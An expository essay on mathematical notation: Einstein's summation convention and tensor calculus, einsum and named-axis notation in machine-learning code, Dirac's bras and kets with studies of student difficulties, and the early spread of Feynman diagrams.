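Physicists seem to have taken little notice for the next ten years. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) quotes Einstein's recollection that he did not know of Ricci and Levi-Civita's work in 1912, when he saw that gravity might resemble the geometry of curved surfaces. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a professor of geometry in Zurich, found the calculus only by searching the literature on Einstein's behalf.

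Einstein was slow to adopt new notation. Sauer (2004) points out in *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity wrote the equations of electromagnetism one component at a time, although a compact vector notation was already available. He found tensors harder, and a former classmate, Louis Kollros, remembered him telling Grossmann that he would go mad without his help. In October 1912 Einstein wrote that nothing had ever given him so much trouble, and that he now had enormous respect for the subtler parts of mathematics, which he had previously considered "pure luxury".

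Grossmann had been helping Einstein since they were students, when Einstein used Grossmann's lecture notes to prepare for examinations. According to Sauer's *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013), Grossmann specialised in geometrical construction, including in non-Euclidean geometry. But in the mathematical half of their joint 1913 paper, he followed Ricci and Levi-Civita's more algebraic approach. He also used their methods to absorb the existing vector analysis of four-dimensional spacetime, as *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024) describes. Einstein and Grossmann still wrote the summation signs, and they used Greek letters, not raised indices, to mark the tensors that now have upper indices.

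Experts could check this work before Einstein introduced the summation convention. From March to May 1915, Levi-Civita argued with Einstein by letter about a fault he had found in a proof Einstein had published the year before. *Einstein the Stubborn* (Weinstein, 2012) recounts how Einstein tried to save the proof before giving way. David Hilbert found the central flaw in the same paper that autumn. But Levi-Civita had helped to create tensor calculus, and Hilbert was one of the leading mathematicians in Europe, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary physicist would have managed.

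Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. The convention first appeared in print the following year, in a long review article explaining the theory. He wrote that he had tried to present the mathematics simply enough that readers could follow it without a special study of the literature. The article was therefore a textbook as well as a research paper, and the publisher also sold it separately. In 1919 British astronomers measured the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse and confirmed Einstein's prediction, which made him famous within weeks. Sauer mentions a 1924 bibliography of relativity with close to 4,000 entries.

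The timing suggests that the notation explains little of this spread. Ricci's indices had been available since before 1901 but had attracted few physicists. Interest grew when physicists wanted to understand a new theory that they could not follow without tensors. Feynman diagrams later spread in much the same way, with a new physical theory.

The absolute differential calculus helped to produce general relativity. In November 1915 Einstein called the theory an authentic triumph of that calculus, and he later told Ricci's daughter that her father's investigations had helped him considerably. The summation convention has a weaker claim to have contributed, because it came after the theory was finished. It shortened equations for people who already had a reason to learn tensors.

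### Tensors without indices

In 1928 the French geometer Élie Cartan acknowledged that Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus had been very useful, but complained that its "debauches of indices" hid a geometrical reality that was often very simple.

The complaint is partly about clutter and partly about coordinates. The expression tᵢdⁱ refers to components along particular axes, although the rise in temperature does not depend on the axes. In index-free notation, the expression is t(d), where t takes the walk d and returns a number. The metric tensor becomes g(u, v), which takes two vectors. Dirac's notation for quantum mechanics also avoids coordinates.

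Index-free notation is convenient until a tensor has several slots for vectors. The Riemann tensor, which describes the curvature of spacetime, has one upper index and three lower ones. A physicist who pairs the upper index with a lower one and sums over them has to show which lower one. In index notation, Rⁱⱼᵢₖ pairs the first and third indices, while Rⁱⱼₖᵢ pairs the first and fourth. Without indices, the author has to number the slots or define each operation in words. Einstein's equations for gravity use such a sum.

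The British mathematician Roger Penrose answered the objection about coordinates by keeping the letters and changing their meaning. In his abstract index notation, vⁱ is the whole vector rather than one of its components, and the letter i labels a slot instead of standing for 1, 2 or 3. A repeated letter joins two slots, an operation that mathematicians can define without choosing axes. The formulas look almost the same as Einstein's, so both checks still work. This seems a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't reduce the clutter.

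### The convention in software

Programmers call any array of numbers a "tensor", whether or not it follows the physicists' rules for changing coordinates. In 2011 Mark Wiebe added a function called `einsum` to NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays. It takes a string of index letters and the arrays they describe. In the string `ij,jk`, j appears twice, so by Einstein's rule the function multiplies matching entries and sums over j, which is ordinary matrix multiplication.

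Most programmers use a second form, with an arrow, as in `ij,jk->ik`. The function then sums over every letter that doesn't appear after the arrow. *It's All Just Vectorization* (Fervers, Bullinger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this rule from Einstein's. In `i,i->i`, the letter i appears twice on the left, but the function multiplies two lists entry by entry without summing. In `ij->i`, j appears only once, but the function sums over it.

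The arrow lets programmers express many more operations, but it removes the checks in Einstein's convention. A repeated letter no longer has to mean a sum, and a letter can appear three times, so many misprints are valid instructions for a different calculation.

The details also vary between libraries. Yang and Shan (2026) report in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* that `ii->i` extracts the diagonal of a square array in PyTorch, a library for neural networks, but causes an error in another library. They attribute the differences to the fact that, until recently, nobody had formally defined which expressions are valid.

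### Swapping two letters

Misprints matter in the attention step of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the attention step, each token draws information from the others. The network calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

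In simplified code, the step looks like this:

```
scores  = einsum("qc,kc->qk", Q, K)
weights = softmax(scores / sqrt(length of c), over k)
output  = einsum("qk,kv->qv", weights, V)
```

The letter q runs over the tokens that collect information, and k over the tokens that supply it. Similarly, c runs over the entries of a query or key, and v over the entries of a value.

Suppose a text has two tokens, whose values are the single numbers 10 and 20. The first token's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.6 and 0.4. The first token's output should be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and the second's should be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.

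If the programmer swaps two letters in the last line and types `kq,kv->qv`, the function reads the table of weights by columns instead of rows. The outputs become 0.9 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 21 and 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 9. Neither can be an average of 10 and 20, but the program gives no error message because the table has two rows and two columns and fits either way. If two tokens were drawing on three others, the lengths would not match and the program would stop. But when a text attends to itself, the table is always square, so this check never catches the mistake.

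Fervers and colleagues give an example with one wrong letter, which also runs only if two axes have the same length. The equivalent here is `qk,qv->qv`. Each token's weights then multiply its own value, and since the weights add up to 1, the attention step returns its input unchanged, as 10 and 20. The rest of the network might still learn something useful, so the programmer could easily mistake the bug for a slightly disappointing model.

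### Naming the axes

The letters in an `einsum` call label the axes only for that call. The array itself identifies its axes by position, so the programmer has to remember what each one means. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021) proposes giving the axes permanent names. An image then has axes called height and width, in no particular order, and the programmer specifies by name which axis an operation acts on.

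Their main example is the usual published formula for attention, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The formula does not show whether the rows of Q are tokens or features, or whether softmax makes the weights add up to 1 over the queries or over the keys. In their notation, with square brackets in place of the names they print under each operation, it becomes

```
softmax[seq]( Q ⊙[key] K / √|key| ) ⊙[seq] V
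```

The symbol ⊙ with an axis name means "multiply matching entries and sum over this axis". The key axis holds the entries of a query or key, and the seq axis holds the tokens that supply information. The formula is for one query. To handle many queries, or a batch of texts, an author adds axes to the arrays and leaves the formula unchanged. With ordinary indices, the author would have to add a letter throughout the formula for each new axis.

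Named axes would prevent the swap in the previous example, because the order of the axes in the table of weights would no longer matter. They would not prevent every silent mistake. In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same tokens, so the author has to rename one of the two seq axes, perhaps to seq′. If a programmer then applies softmax over the wrong one of these axes, the calculation is still valid but the weights are wrong.

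Fervers and colleagues promote a rival notation called einx, which puts brackets around the axes to sum over. Their software rejects their own misprint because the brackets are inconsistent. But it would accept `[k] q, [k] v -> q v`, which repeats the swap, because the axis names are still attached to the line of code rather than to the array.

The case for named axes rests on argument and examples. Chiang and colleagues show that several published formulas are ambiguous, but they do not measure how often people misread them or whether names would help. Fervers and colleagues compare pieces of code and measure running times, not programmers' mistakes. Yang and Shan defined `einsum` in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They found named axes easier to work with because they did not have to keep track of the axes' order. They also proved rules for rearranging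 calculations safely. Summing an array before copying it along a new axis can give a different answer from copying it first, and in one of their examples the results differ by a factor of 2.

So far, few machine-learning researchers have adopted named axes in their code. Fervers and colleagues searched 11,898 public code repositories linked from papers at major machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. They found `einsum` in 35 per cent and einops, a library with a similar arrow notation, in 21 per cent. None of the four named-axis libraries they counted reached 1 per cent. The search did not cover PyTorch's own named tensors or the formulas in the papers, which Chiang and colleagues most wanted to change.

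The comparison is also biased against named axes, because `einsum` comes with the libraries researchers already use, while named axes often require another library and changes to existing code. Named axes have done better outside those conferences. A GitHub search in September 2025 found xarray, a library for arrays with labelled axes, in about 184,000 files, compared with 164,000 for einops and 431,000 for `einsum`.

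## Dirac's bras and kets

Nearly every physicist learns the bras and kets that Paul Dirac introduced for quantum mechanics. They let a physicist refer to the state of a particle without first choosing coordinates, much as index-free notation lets geometers refer to tensors. The notation also makes the next step in many calculations easy to see, though critics argue that it makes some wrong steps look just as natural.

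### States, kets and bras

In quantum mechanics, a state is a complete description of a physical system, from which a physicist can calculate the probability of each result of a measurement. An electron's spin, for example, behaves like a tiny magnet. When it is measured along a vertical axis, the result is always either up or down, but before the measurement its state can be a combination of the two.

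Dirac wrote a state as a ket, such as |ψ⟩. The bar and the angle show that it is a state, and whatever stands between them is only a label. One possible state of the spin is

|ψ⟩ = 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩.

A ket is a vector. In the state 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩, |up⟩ and |down⟩ serve as the axes, and 0.6 and 0.8 are the components. The probability of each result is the square of its component, so a measurement gives "up" with probability 0.36 and "down" with probability 0.64.

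A bra, such as ⟨up|, takes a ket and returns a number, the inner product of the two states. For this spin, ⟨up|ψ⟩ is 0.6. If another state |φ⟩ is 0.8|up⟩ + 0.6|down⟩, then ⟨φ|ψ⟩ is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The coefficients can be complex numbers, which may include i, the square root of −1. The probability is then the square of the coefficient's size, and swapping the two states in an inner product changes i to −i in the result.

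An operator turns one ket into another, and physicists represent each quantity they can measure by an operator. Suppose S leaves |up⟩ alone and turns |down⟩ into −|down⟩, so that "up" counts as +1 and "down" as −1. Then S|ψ⟩ is 0.6|up⟩ − 0.8|down⟩, and ⟨ψ|S|ψ⟩ is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The value −0.28 is the average result of many measurements on spins in the state |ψ⟩.

The order of the symbols shows whether a product of a bra and a ket is a number or an operator. The product ⟨φ|ψ⟩ is a number, but |ψ⟩⟨φ| is an operator, because it takes a ket |χ⟩ and returns |ψ⟩ multiplied by the number ⟨φ|χ⟩. Readers can check that both sides of an equation are the same kind of object, much as they can check that the free indices match. An equation with a ket on one side and a number on the other must contain a mistake.

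### Inserting a complete set of states

The operator |up⟩⟨up| turns the first state above into 0.6|up⟩, and |down⟩⟨down| turns it into 0.8|down⟩. Adding the two results restores |ψ⟩. The same is true of any state of the spin, so

|up⟩⟨up| + |down⟩⟨down| = 1,

where 1 is the operator that changes nothing. Physicists call |up⟩ and |down⟩ a complete set of states.

A particle on a line has a position state |x⟩ for every point x, so the sum becomes an integral, ∫ |x⟩⟨x| dx = 1. The inner product ⟨x|ψ⟩ is the particle's wave function, usually written ψ(x), and |ψ(x)|² measures how likely the particle is to be near x.

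Now let |n⟩ be the state with the nth allowed energy. The probability of finding that energy is the square of ⟨n|ψ⟩, but this abstract expression gives a physicist nothing to calculate with. Inserting the complete set of position states solves the problem:

⟨n|ψ⟩ = ∫ ⟨n|x⟩⟨x|ψ⟩ dx = ∫ φₙ(x) ψ(x) dx.

Here φₙ(x) is the wave function of |n⟩, assumed to be real for simplicity. The abstract expression is now an integral of two ordinary functions.

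The step feels automatic because the writer only replaces a vertical bar with |x⟩⟨x| and adds an integral sign. The same move turns ⟨p|ψ⟩, the wave function for momentum, into ∫ ⟨p|x⟩⟨x|ψ⟩ dx, which is a standard operation called a Fourier transform. Between two operators A and B, a complete set of states |n⟩ gives

⟨φ|AB|ψ⟩ = Σₙ ⟨φ|A|n⟩⟨n|B|ψ⟩,

which is the rule for multiplying matrices. As with the du's in Leibniz's chain rule, a user who has forgotten the theorem can reconstruct it from the look of the symbols. Even the physicist Gieres, in *Mathematical surprises and Dirac's formalism in quantum mechanics*, one of the notation's main critics, calls this its "great power".

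### The date of the notation

Dirac (1939) presented the system in only three pages, in *A new notation for quantum mechanics*. *Paul Adrien Maurice Dirac (1902-1984)*, a page on nLab, an online mathematics and physics reference, quotes his reasons. He thought notation "not of primary importance", but believed that a good one could help a theory develop by making the important combinations of quantities easy to write and the unimportant ones "difficult or impossible". According to nLab, the names "bra" and "ket", the two halves of "bracket", come from the paper's last line.

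Dirac rewrote his textbook, *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics*, in the new notation for its third edition in 1947. Weinstein (2025), in *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem*, credits the notation to the first edition of 1930 and cites a section on "Bra and Ket Vectors". This is almost certainly a mistake, because Dirac called the notation new in 1939, and in the 1930 edition he wrote states as ψ and their partners as φ. Efros (2022), in *On the representation-free formalism in quantum theory*, cites the same part of the book from the fourth edition of 1958, so Weinstein probably used a later edition too.

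Weinstein also points out that Dirac was using a bracket-like symbol for inner products in 1927. Dirac's new step in 1939 was to cut the bracket in two and give each half its own meaning.

Bras and kets, like Einstein's summation convention, came after the theory they express, so they can't explain how that theory was first developed. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger created the two main forms of quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, and John von Neumann published a rigorous account in 1932.

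### Textbooks and quantum computers

Later textbooks adopted the notation to different degrees. According to Efros, Albert Messiah's textbook follows Dirac's version in full, and the one by Claude Cohen-Tannoudji, Bernard Diu and Franck Laloë follows it in part. Steven Weinberg declined to use it. Gieres describes Dirac's formalism as the standard mathematical language of quantum physics in recent decades, but he also lists good textbooks that use little or none of it.

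Dirac had shared a Nobel Prize in 1933 and his textbook was already famous, so prestige and teaching probably helped the notation spread. Citations are almost useless for measuring that spread. An undated catalogue entry for Dirac's 1939 paper lists 198 citations, far fewer than the number of physicists who use bras and kets every day.

The notation also suits quantum computing, and the standard textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang uses it. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩. Three qubits have eight basic states, from |000⟩ to |111⟩. A physicist can write an equal combination of the first and last as

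(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2.

The same state written as a column of components needs eight entries, six of them zero, and the reader has to remember which row belongs to which basis state. For ten qubits the column has 1,024 entries, while the version with kets still has two terms. Much of this convenience comes from being able to put any label inside a ket. The University of Manchester's *Just enough on Dirac Notation*, for instance, labels the energy states of hydrogen |n, l, m⟩, after the three numbers that identify them.

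### One particle, two answers

Gieres's best example of what can go wrong is a particle in a box. The particle moves along a line between hard walls at x = −a and x = a, and its wave function must be zero at both. Suppose that the wave function is an upside-down parabola,

ψ(x) = N(a² − x²),

where N = √15/(4a^(5/2)) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The energy operator is H, and the problem is to find the mean of H², the average of the squared energy. Inside the box, H takes the second derivative of a function and multiplies it by −ħ²/(2m), where m is the particle's mass and ħ is a constant of nature.

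One method is to apply H twice. The second derivative of the parabola is −2N, so Hψ is the constant ħ²N/m. The second derivative of a constant is zero, so H²ψ is zero, and so is the mean.

The other method uses the allowed energies, which are Eₙ = n²π²ħ²/(8ma²) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The integral from the previous calculation, ∫ φₙ(x) ψ(x) dx, gives a probability of 960/(π⁶n⁶) for each odd n and zero for each even n. The lowest energy therefore has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Multiplying each squared energy by its probability and adding the results gives

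15ħ⁴/(π²m²a⁴) × (1 + 1/9 + 1/25 + …) = 15ħ⁴/(8m²a⁴),

because the series in brackets adds up to π²/8.

The second answer is right. Every allowed energy is greater than zero, so the average of their squares cannot be zero. The first method goes wrong by treating H as only an instruction to differentiate. An operator also has a domain, the set of functions to which it applies, and every function in the domain of H must be zero at the walls. The parabola meets this condition, but Hψ is a non-zero constant right up to the walls, so H does not apply to it. The integral in the first method is zero, but it is not the mean of H².

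Gieres avoids the problem by applying H once to each copy of ψ. The mean is then the integral of (Hψ)² across the box, which is (ħ²N/m)² × 2a, or 15ħ⁴/(8m²a⁴) again.

A second contradiction concerns a particle on a ring. Its position is an angle θ between 0 and 2π, and L is the operator for its angular momentum, which takes the derivative with respect to θ and multiplies it by ħ/i. The product rule for derivatives gives Lθ − θL = ħ/i. Now take a state |m⟩ in which the angular momentum is exactly mħ (here m is a whole number, not a mass). Letting L act on the bra in the first term and on the ket in the second gives

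⟨m|Lθ − θL|m⟩ = mħ⟨m|θ|m⟩ − mħ⟨m|θ|m⟩ = 0.

But the product rule gives ħ/i for the same expression, so ħ/i appears to equal zero. The calculation again applies an operator outside its domain. A function in the domain of L must have the same value at 0 and 2π, since these are the same point on the ring. Multiplying the wave function of |m⟩ by θ makes it zero at 0 but not at 2π.

### The notation or the abstraction

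Both contradictions can be stated without bras or kets. Gieres presents all seven of his examples in wave mechanics, with ordinary functions and derivatives, and says that the same problems occur in every formulation of quantum theory. He objects that Dirac's formalism makes them harder, and perhaps impossible, to clear up.

Part of the criticism concerns the abstract ket. A reader can check whether a wave function for the box is zero at the walls, but the symbol |ψ⟩ does not show those values. This is an objection to working without coordinates, so it would also apply to other coordinate-free notations.

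Mathematicians write an inner product with a comma, so the wrong calculation for the box is ⟨ψ, HHψ⟩ and the correct one is ⟨Hψ, Hψ⟩. Dirac's rules allow an operator between a bra and a ket to act in either direction, so both calculations become ⟨ψ|HH|ψ⟩. Gieres notes that a strict user of the notation has no other way to write the correct calculation. By Dirac's own standard of 1939, this is a defect in the notation, because it makes an important distinction difficult to write.

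Gieres still recommends bras and kets for wave functions, but suggests writing |Hψ⟩ where it helps and not assuming that an operator can act to the left. He also accepts that every expression is well defined when a system has a finite number of basic states, as a spin does. A quantum computer with a fixed number of qubits is also such a system, so his main objection does not apply to one of the notation's most important modern uses.

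### Replies and repairs

Physicists can reply that the notation nearly always gives the right answer, and that physics does not need the rigour of mathematics. Gieres grants much of this. He thinks a physicist may leave out technical details as long as a mathematician could supply them, and he blames many mathematicians for refusing to make an effort. He quotes the mathematician Jean Dieudonné, who wrote that the way some physicists handled these theories "truly borders on the delirium". But a parabola in a box is an ordinary case, and Gieres adds that similar contradictions led some researchers to question the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which a magnetic field influences electrons that never pass through it.

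Efros defends the abstraction but not the notation, arguing that physicists need coordinate-free equations for general results and can check the domains with wave functions before moving to the abstract version. This is a sensible answer to the complaint about walls, though it depends on people remembering to check.

Mathematicians had a rigorous version of quantum mechanics before Dirac published his notation. Von Neumann defined each operator together with its domain and wrote inner products with a comma. He also refused to use position states, because ⟨x|x′⟩ is a delta function, which is infinite when x = x′ and zero otherwise. A ket |x⟩ would therefore have infinite length, whereas a state must have length 1. As Weinstein describes, von Neumann instead worked with ranges of positions, for example by finding the probability that a particle is between two points.

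A later theory, the rigged Hilbert space, accommodates |x⟩ by placing the ordinary space of states between two others. The smaller contains only well-behaved functions, and the larger contains objects such as |x⟩, which make sense only when they act on those functions. If the smaller space includes only functions to which H can be applied any number of times, it excludes the parabola, and the first contradiction cannot arise. Gieres considers most theories of this kind too complicated for ordinary use.

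Efros instead proposes a notation in which the two calculations for the box are ψ · HHψ and Hψ · Hψ. It keeps labelled states and complete sets, and it shows which state each operator acts on. Efros suggests students might also find it easier because it resembles the dot product they already know. That is plausible, but Efros does not test it.

### Students and Dirac notation

Students make mistakes with the existing notation. Singh and Marshman (2015), in *Investigating Student Difficulties with Dirac Notation*, gave five multiple-choice questions to 39 physics graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh. Fifteen had taken eleven weeks of graduate quantum mechanics and 24 had taken almost two semesters, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

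| Subject of the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recognising wave functions for position and momentum | 85% |
| Writing those wave functions as integrals | 51% |
| Expanding a state, and the probability of a position | 31% |
| An operator acting on a wave function | 54% |
| The probability of a result, written in two notations | 41% |

Many answers contradicted each other. In the first question, 90 per cent accepted that ψ(x) = ⟨x|ψ⟩. In the next, 36 per cent chose an answer that included the false equation ⟨x|ψ⟩ = ∫ xψ(x) dx. In an interview, one student did not like the idea that ψ(x) "should just pop out", because an inner product should be a number. He had not realised that ψ(x) is a number for any particular x.

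In the fourth question, the expressions Q(x)⟨x|ψ⟩ and Q(x)ψ(x) differed only in how they wrote the wave function, but 41 per cent of students accepted one and not the other. The most common response to the third question was to accept |ψ⟩ = ∫ |p⟩⟨p|ψ⟩ dp but reject |ψ⟩ = ∫ ψ(x)|x⟩ dx, although both come from inserting a complete set of states. The second has the number ψ(x) in front of the ket instead of the familiar pattern of bars and angles, and these students seem to have learned that pattern better than the reason for it.

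The study had no control group answering the same questions in another notation, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes came from Dirac's notation. Students' answers are also commonly inconsistent elsewhere in quantum mechanics. *Review of Student Difficulties in Upper-Level Quantum Mechanics* (Singh and Marshman, 2015) reports that about one student in ten produced a certain false equation about energy measurements unprompted, but more than a third agreed with it when a question stated it.

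Dirac's notation looks much better in another of their papers, *Student difficulties with the probability distribution for measuring energy and position* (Singh and Marshman, 2015), but the two sets of undergraduate questions it reports differed in more than notation. Of 272 students, 85 per cent recognised the probability of a position in Dirac notation, and 91 per cent recognised the probability of an energy. On four questions about given wave functions, two of which used Gieres's parabola, only about 20 per cent of 210 students were right, which is no better than guessing among five options. The questions in Dirac notation asked whether a general rule was true, while the others combined several statements about particular cases, and two of the others also asked what would happen later.

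The closest to a fair comparison was a question that gave the same rule in both notations. Sixty-seven per cent of students accepted the Dirac version and 60 per cent accepted the wave-function version. This small gap may understate the difference, because interviews suggested that some students used the Dirac version to work out the other.

From interviews with students, Elizabeth Gire and Edward Price identified four structural features of quantum notations that could help explain such differences. *Using multiple representations to improve student understanding of quantum states* (Marshman, Maries and Singh, 2025) draws on their work. One feature, individuation, is how clearly a notation separates the important parts of an expression. In 0.6|up⟩ + 0.8|down⟩, each possible result has its own term, so a student can find each probability from its coefficient. The parabola has no separate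 part for each energy, so finding the probabilities takes an integral.

Externalisation is how much of the information is on the page rather than in the reader's memory. With a column of eight numbers for three qubits, the reader has to remember what each row means, while kets include the labels. The other two features are compactness and symbolic support for computational rules, which is how easily the reader can see what to do next from the look of the symbols, as when inserting |x⟩⟨x| at a vertical bar. The features help predict which tasks a notation will suit, but they do not rank notations overall. For instance, a student still needs the wave function to find the chance that a particle is in the left half of a box.

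Marshman and colleagues tested 85 undergraduates and 97 PhD students on translating between notations after ordinary lectures. Among the PhD students, 79 per cent could rewrite ⟨p|p′⟩ without Dirac's symbols, as a delta function. Another question asked in words for the same function, describing it as the wave function, in terms of momentum, of a state of definite momentum. Only 54 per cent of the 68 who received that question could write the function down. Some students could evidently convert the symbols without knowing what they stood for.

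Only 43 per cent of the undergraduates could explain how to obtain a position wave function from |ψ⟩. Students at four other universities scored much higher when they only had to recognise the formula. Of these 184 students, 89 per cent chose an answer that included the correct formula, although guessing alone would have produced 60 per cent because three of the five options included it.

After a tutorial on translating between notations, the undergraduates' average score for rewriting ⟨x|p′⟩ rose from 15 to 83 per cent, and the PhD students' from 68 to 93 per cent. The notation had not changed, so a high error rate in one course is weak evidence against the notation. At the end of the semester, 75 per cent of those who had done the tutorial answered a related question correctly, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. This comparison is less reliable, because the tutorial group included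 PhD students, while the other group did not and came from different universities.

The order of topics in a course may also matter. Some courses begin with spin and introduce Dirac notation immediately, while others begin with wave functions and often leave it until much later. Riihiluoma, Topdemir and Thompson (2025) interviewed six students from a course that began with spin for *Symbolic forms analysis of expressions for probability in Dirac and wave function notations*. All six treated kets as vectors and compared brackets to dot products, which is how the notation is meant to be understood. With so few students, and none from a course that began with wave functions, the interviews cannot show which order works better.

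A student whom Riihiluoma and colleagues call Enoch wrote an equation with ψ(x) on the left and a sum of kets on the right. Near the end of the interview, he noticed that the two sides were different kinds of expression, a function of x and a sum of vectors, and said that the equation was wrong.

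## How Feynman diagrams spread

A Feynman diagram is a line drawing that stands for one term in a calculation about particles. The American physicist Richard Feynman introduced the diagrams in 1948 for quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces, and physicists now use them in many other fields. The historian David Kaiser (2005) traced their early spread author by author in *Drawing Theories Apart*, so there is better evidence about who learned this notation, and from whom, than for bras and kets.

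### From a drawing to a formula

Two electrons repel each other. In quantum electrodynamics they do so by exchanging photons, the particles of light. In this diagram, time runs up the page:

```
3           4
 \         /
  \       /
   5~~~~~6
  /       \
 /         \
1           2
```

One electron starts at point 1 and the other at point 2. The second electron emits a photon at 6 and recoils towards 4. The first absorbs the photon at 5 and moves off towards 3.

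To find the probability of this event, a physicist translates each part of the drawing into a factor. The line from 1 to 5 becomes K(5,1), the amplitude for an electron to travel between those points. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability, like the coefficients in a ket. The wavy line becomes P(5,6), the amplitude for the photon's journey. Each vertex, where the photon meets an electron, contributes a factor of e, the electron's charge. Apart from some matrices that keep track of spin, the whole diagram becomes

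e² ∫∫ K(3,5) K(4,6) P(5,6) K(5,1) K(6,2),

where the integrals add up the contributions from every place and time at which points 5 and 6 could be. Because electrons are identical, there is a second diagram in which they swap destinations, and the physicist subtracts its term before squaring.

The electrons can also exchange two or more photons. Each extra photon adds two vertices and so a factor of e², which is about 1/137 in suitable units. The terms therefore shrink quickly, and a physicist can stop after the first few. But the number of diagrams grows. For an electron scattering from an electromagnetic field, Kaiser's *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* gives one diagram with a single vertex, one with three vertices and seven with five. A much longer calculation by Tom Kinoshita at Cornell needed 891 diagrams.

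### What the diagrams replaced

Before 1948, physicists had to find all these terms by algebra. In the mid-1930s one of Werner Heisenberg's students attempted a calculation up to e⁴ and got hundreds of terms, some four or five lines long. Physicists could easily omit a term or confuse it with another.

The older method produced so many terms partly because it used a separate term for each order in which the same events could happen. It needed one term for a photon going from the second electron to the first and another for a photon going the other way. In a Feynman diagram, one wavy line covers both cases, because the integrals include times when vertex 5 comes before vertex 6 and times when it comes after. Four vertices can occur in 24 different orders, so a single diagram can replace up to 24 terms.

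Many of the terms also came out as infinity. By 1948 Julian Schwinger at Harvard had found a way to remove the infinities without diagrams, and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had developed a similar method in Japan. Schwinger transformed the equations to take out the effects of short-lived "virtual" particles, and each further level of accuracy required another round of longer algebra. According to *Bringing QFT to the masses*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on quantum field theory, even Schwinger probably could not have extended the method to higher levels. To reach the next level with diagrams, a physicist draws every arrangement with two more vertices and translates each one by the same rules as before.

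Freeman Dyson, a young English physicist, showed in *The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger, and Feynman* (1949) that Feynman's and Schwinger's theories were equivalent. According to the abstract, his procedure makes Schwinger's theory simpler to use, and the simplification is greater for more complicated problems. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the two theories were informationally but not computationally equivalent.

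The diagrams helped physicists keep track of terms but not do the algebra inside each one. In 1949 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used them to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism up to e⁴, and got 1.001147 in units where the simplest theory gives 1. This agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later, other physicists found a series of algebraic mistakes. Correcting them changed only the fifth decimal place of the total, but the e⁴ term, the new part of the calculation, had been about nine times too large. The agreement with experiment had probably made people less inclined to check the algebra.

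### Learning in person

Feynman first presented the diagrams to 28 theorists at a private meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. His talk came after a day-long lecture by Schwinger, and nobody seemed able to follow it. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller interrupted with objections, and others asked what the rules were. Even Hans Bethe, Feynman's senior colleague at Cornell, needed repeated coaching afterwards.

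Dyson had talked at length with both Feynman and Schwinger in 1948. His two papers of 1949 came out months before Feynman's. Dyson's papers gave step-by-step rules for drawing the diagrams and translating them into mathematical expressions, derived those rules from established theory, and showed how to remove the infinities at any level of accuracy. For years, physicists cited them more often than Feynman's.

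Dyson also taught the diagrams in person. In the autumn of 1948 he moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had begun to take more young theorists for two-year stays after their doctorates. Their new building was not ready, so Dyson and eleven others, including Karplus and Kroll, shared one office for much of the autumn. He taught them the method there and organised joint calculations. The group then took teaching jobs around the country and trained their own students.

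Kaiser counted 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. The institute's postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles. All but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. More than 80 per cent of the 114 were graduate students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, and most older physicists did not learn them.

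These figures show who taught whom, but not whether the teaching was necessary. Theoretical physics was a small field, and a young theorist interested in the subject would probably have met somebody from the institute anyway. Places without such contacts are better evidence that the teaching mattered. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson taught, told a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach him the diagrams. Detailed instructions had been in print for years before some departments used them. Those departments may also have had fewer people working on suitable problems, but the written rules were clearly hard to learn from. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs were still exchanging letters about why they got different answers when using the diagrams for the same calculation.

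### The same lines with different meanings

Fewer than 20 per cent of the articles in the *Physical Review* used the diagrams for long calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the job for which Feynman had designed them. More than half were about nuclear particles, where the original method did not work. Experiments suggested that the number corresponding to 1/137 was somewhere between 7 and 57 for nuclear forces. If it is 10, each extra exchange makes a term about ten times larger instead of 137 times smaller, so a physicist can't ignore the complicated diagrams. Feynman warned Enrico Fermi in 1951: "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" (Mesons are among the particles involved in nuclear forces.)

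Physicists continued to draw Feynman diagrams for other purposes, which varied between universities. At Columbia, Kroll taught his students Dyson's rules. At Rochester, Robert Marshak and his students cared less about the rules and used the diagrams as pictures of collisions, to help classify the many new particles produced in accelerators. In the early 1960s, Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley wanted to discard the theory from which Dyson had derived the rules and build a new one from the diagrams. Students' diagrams came to look more like their teachers' and less like those from other departments.

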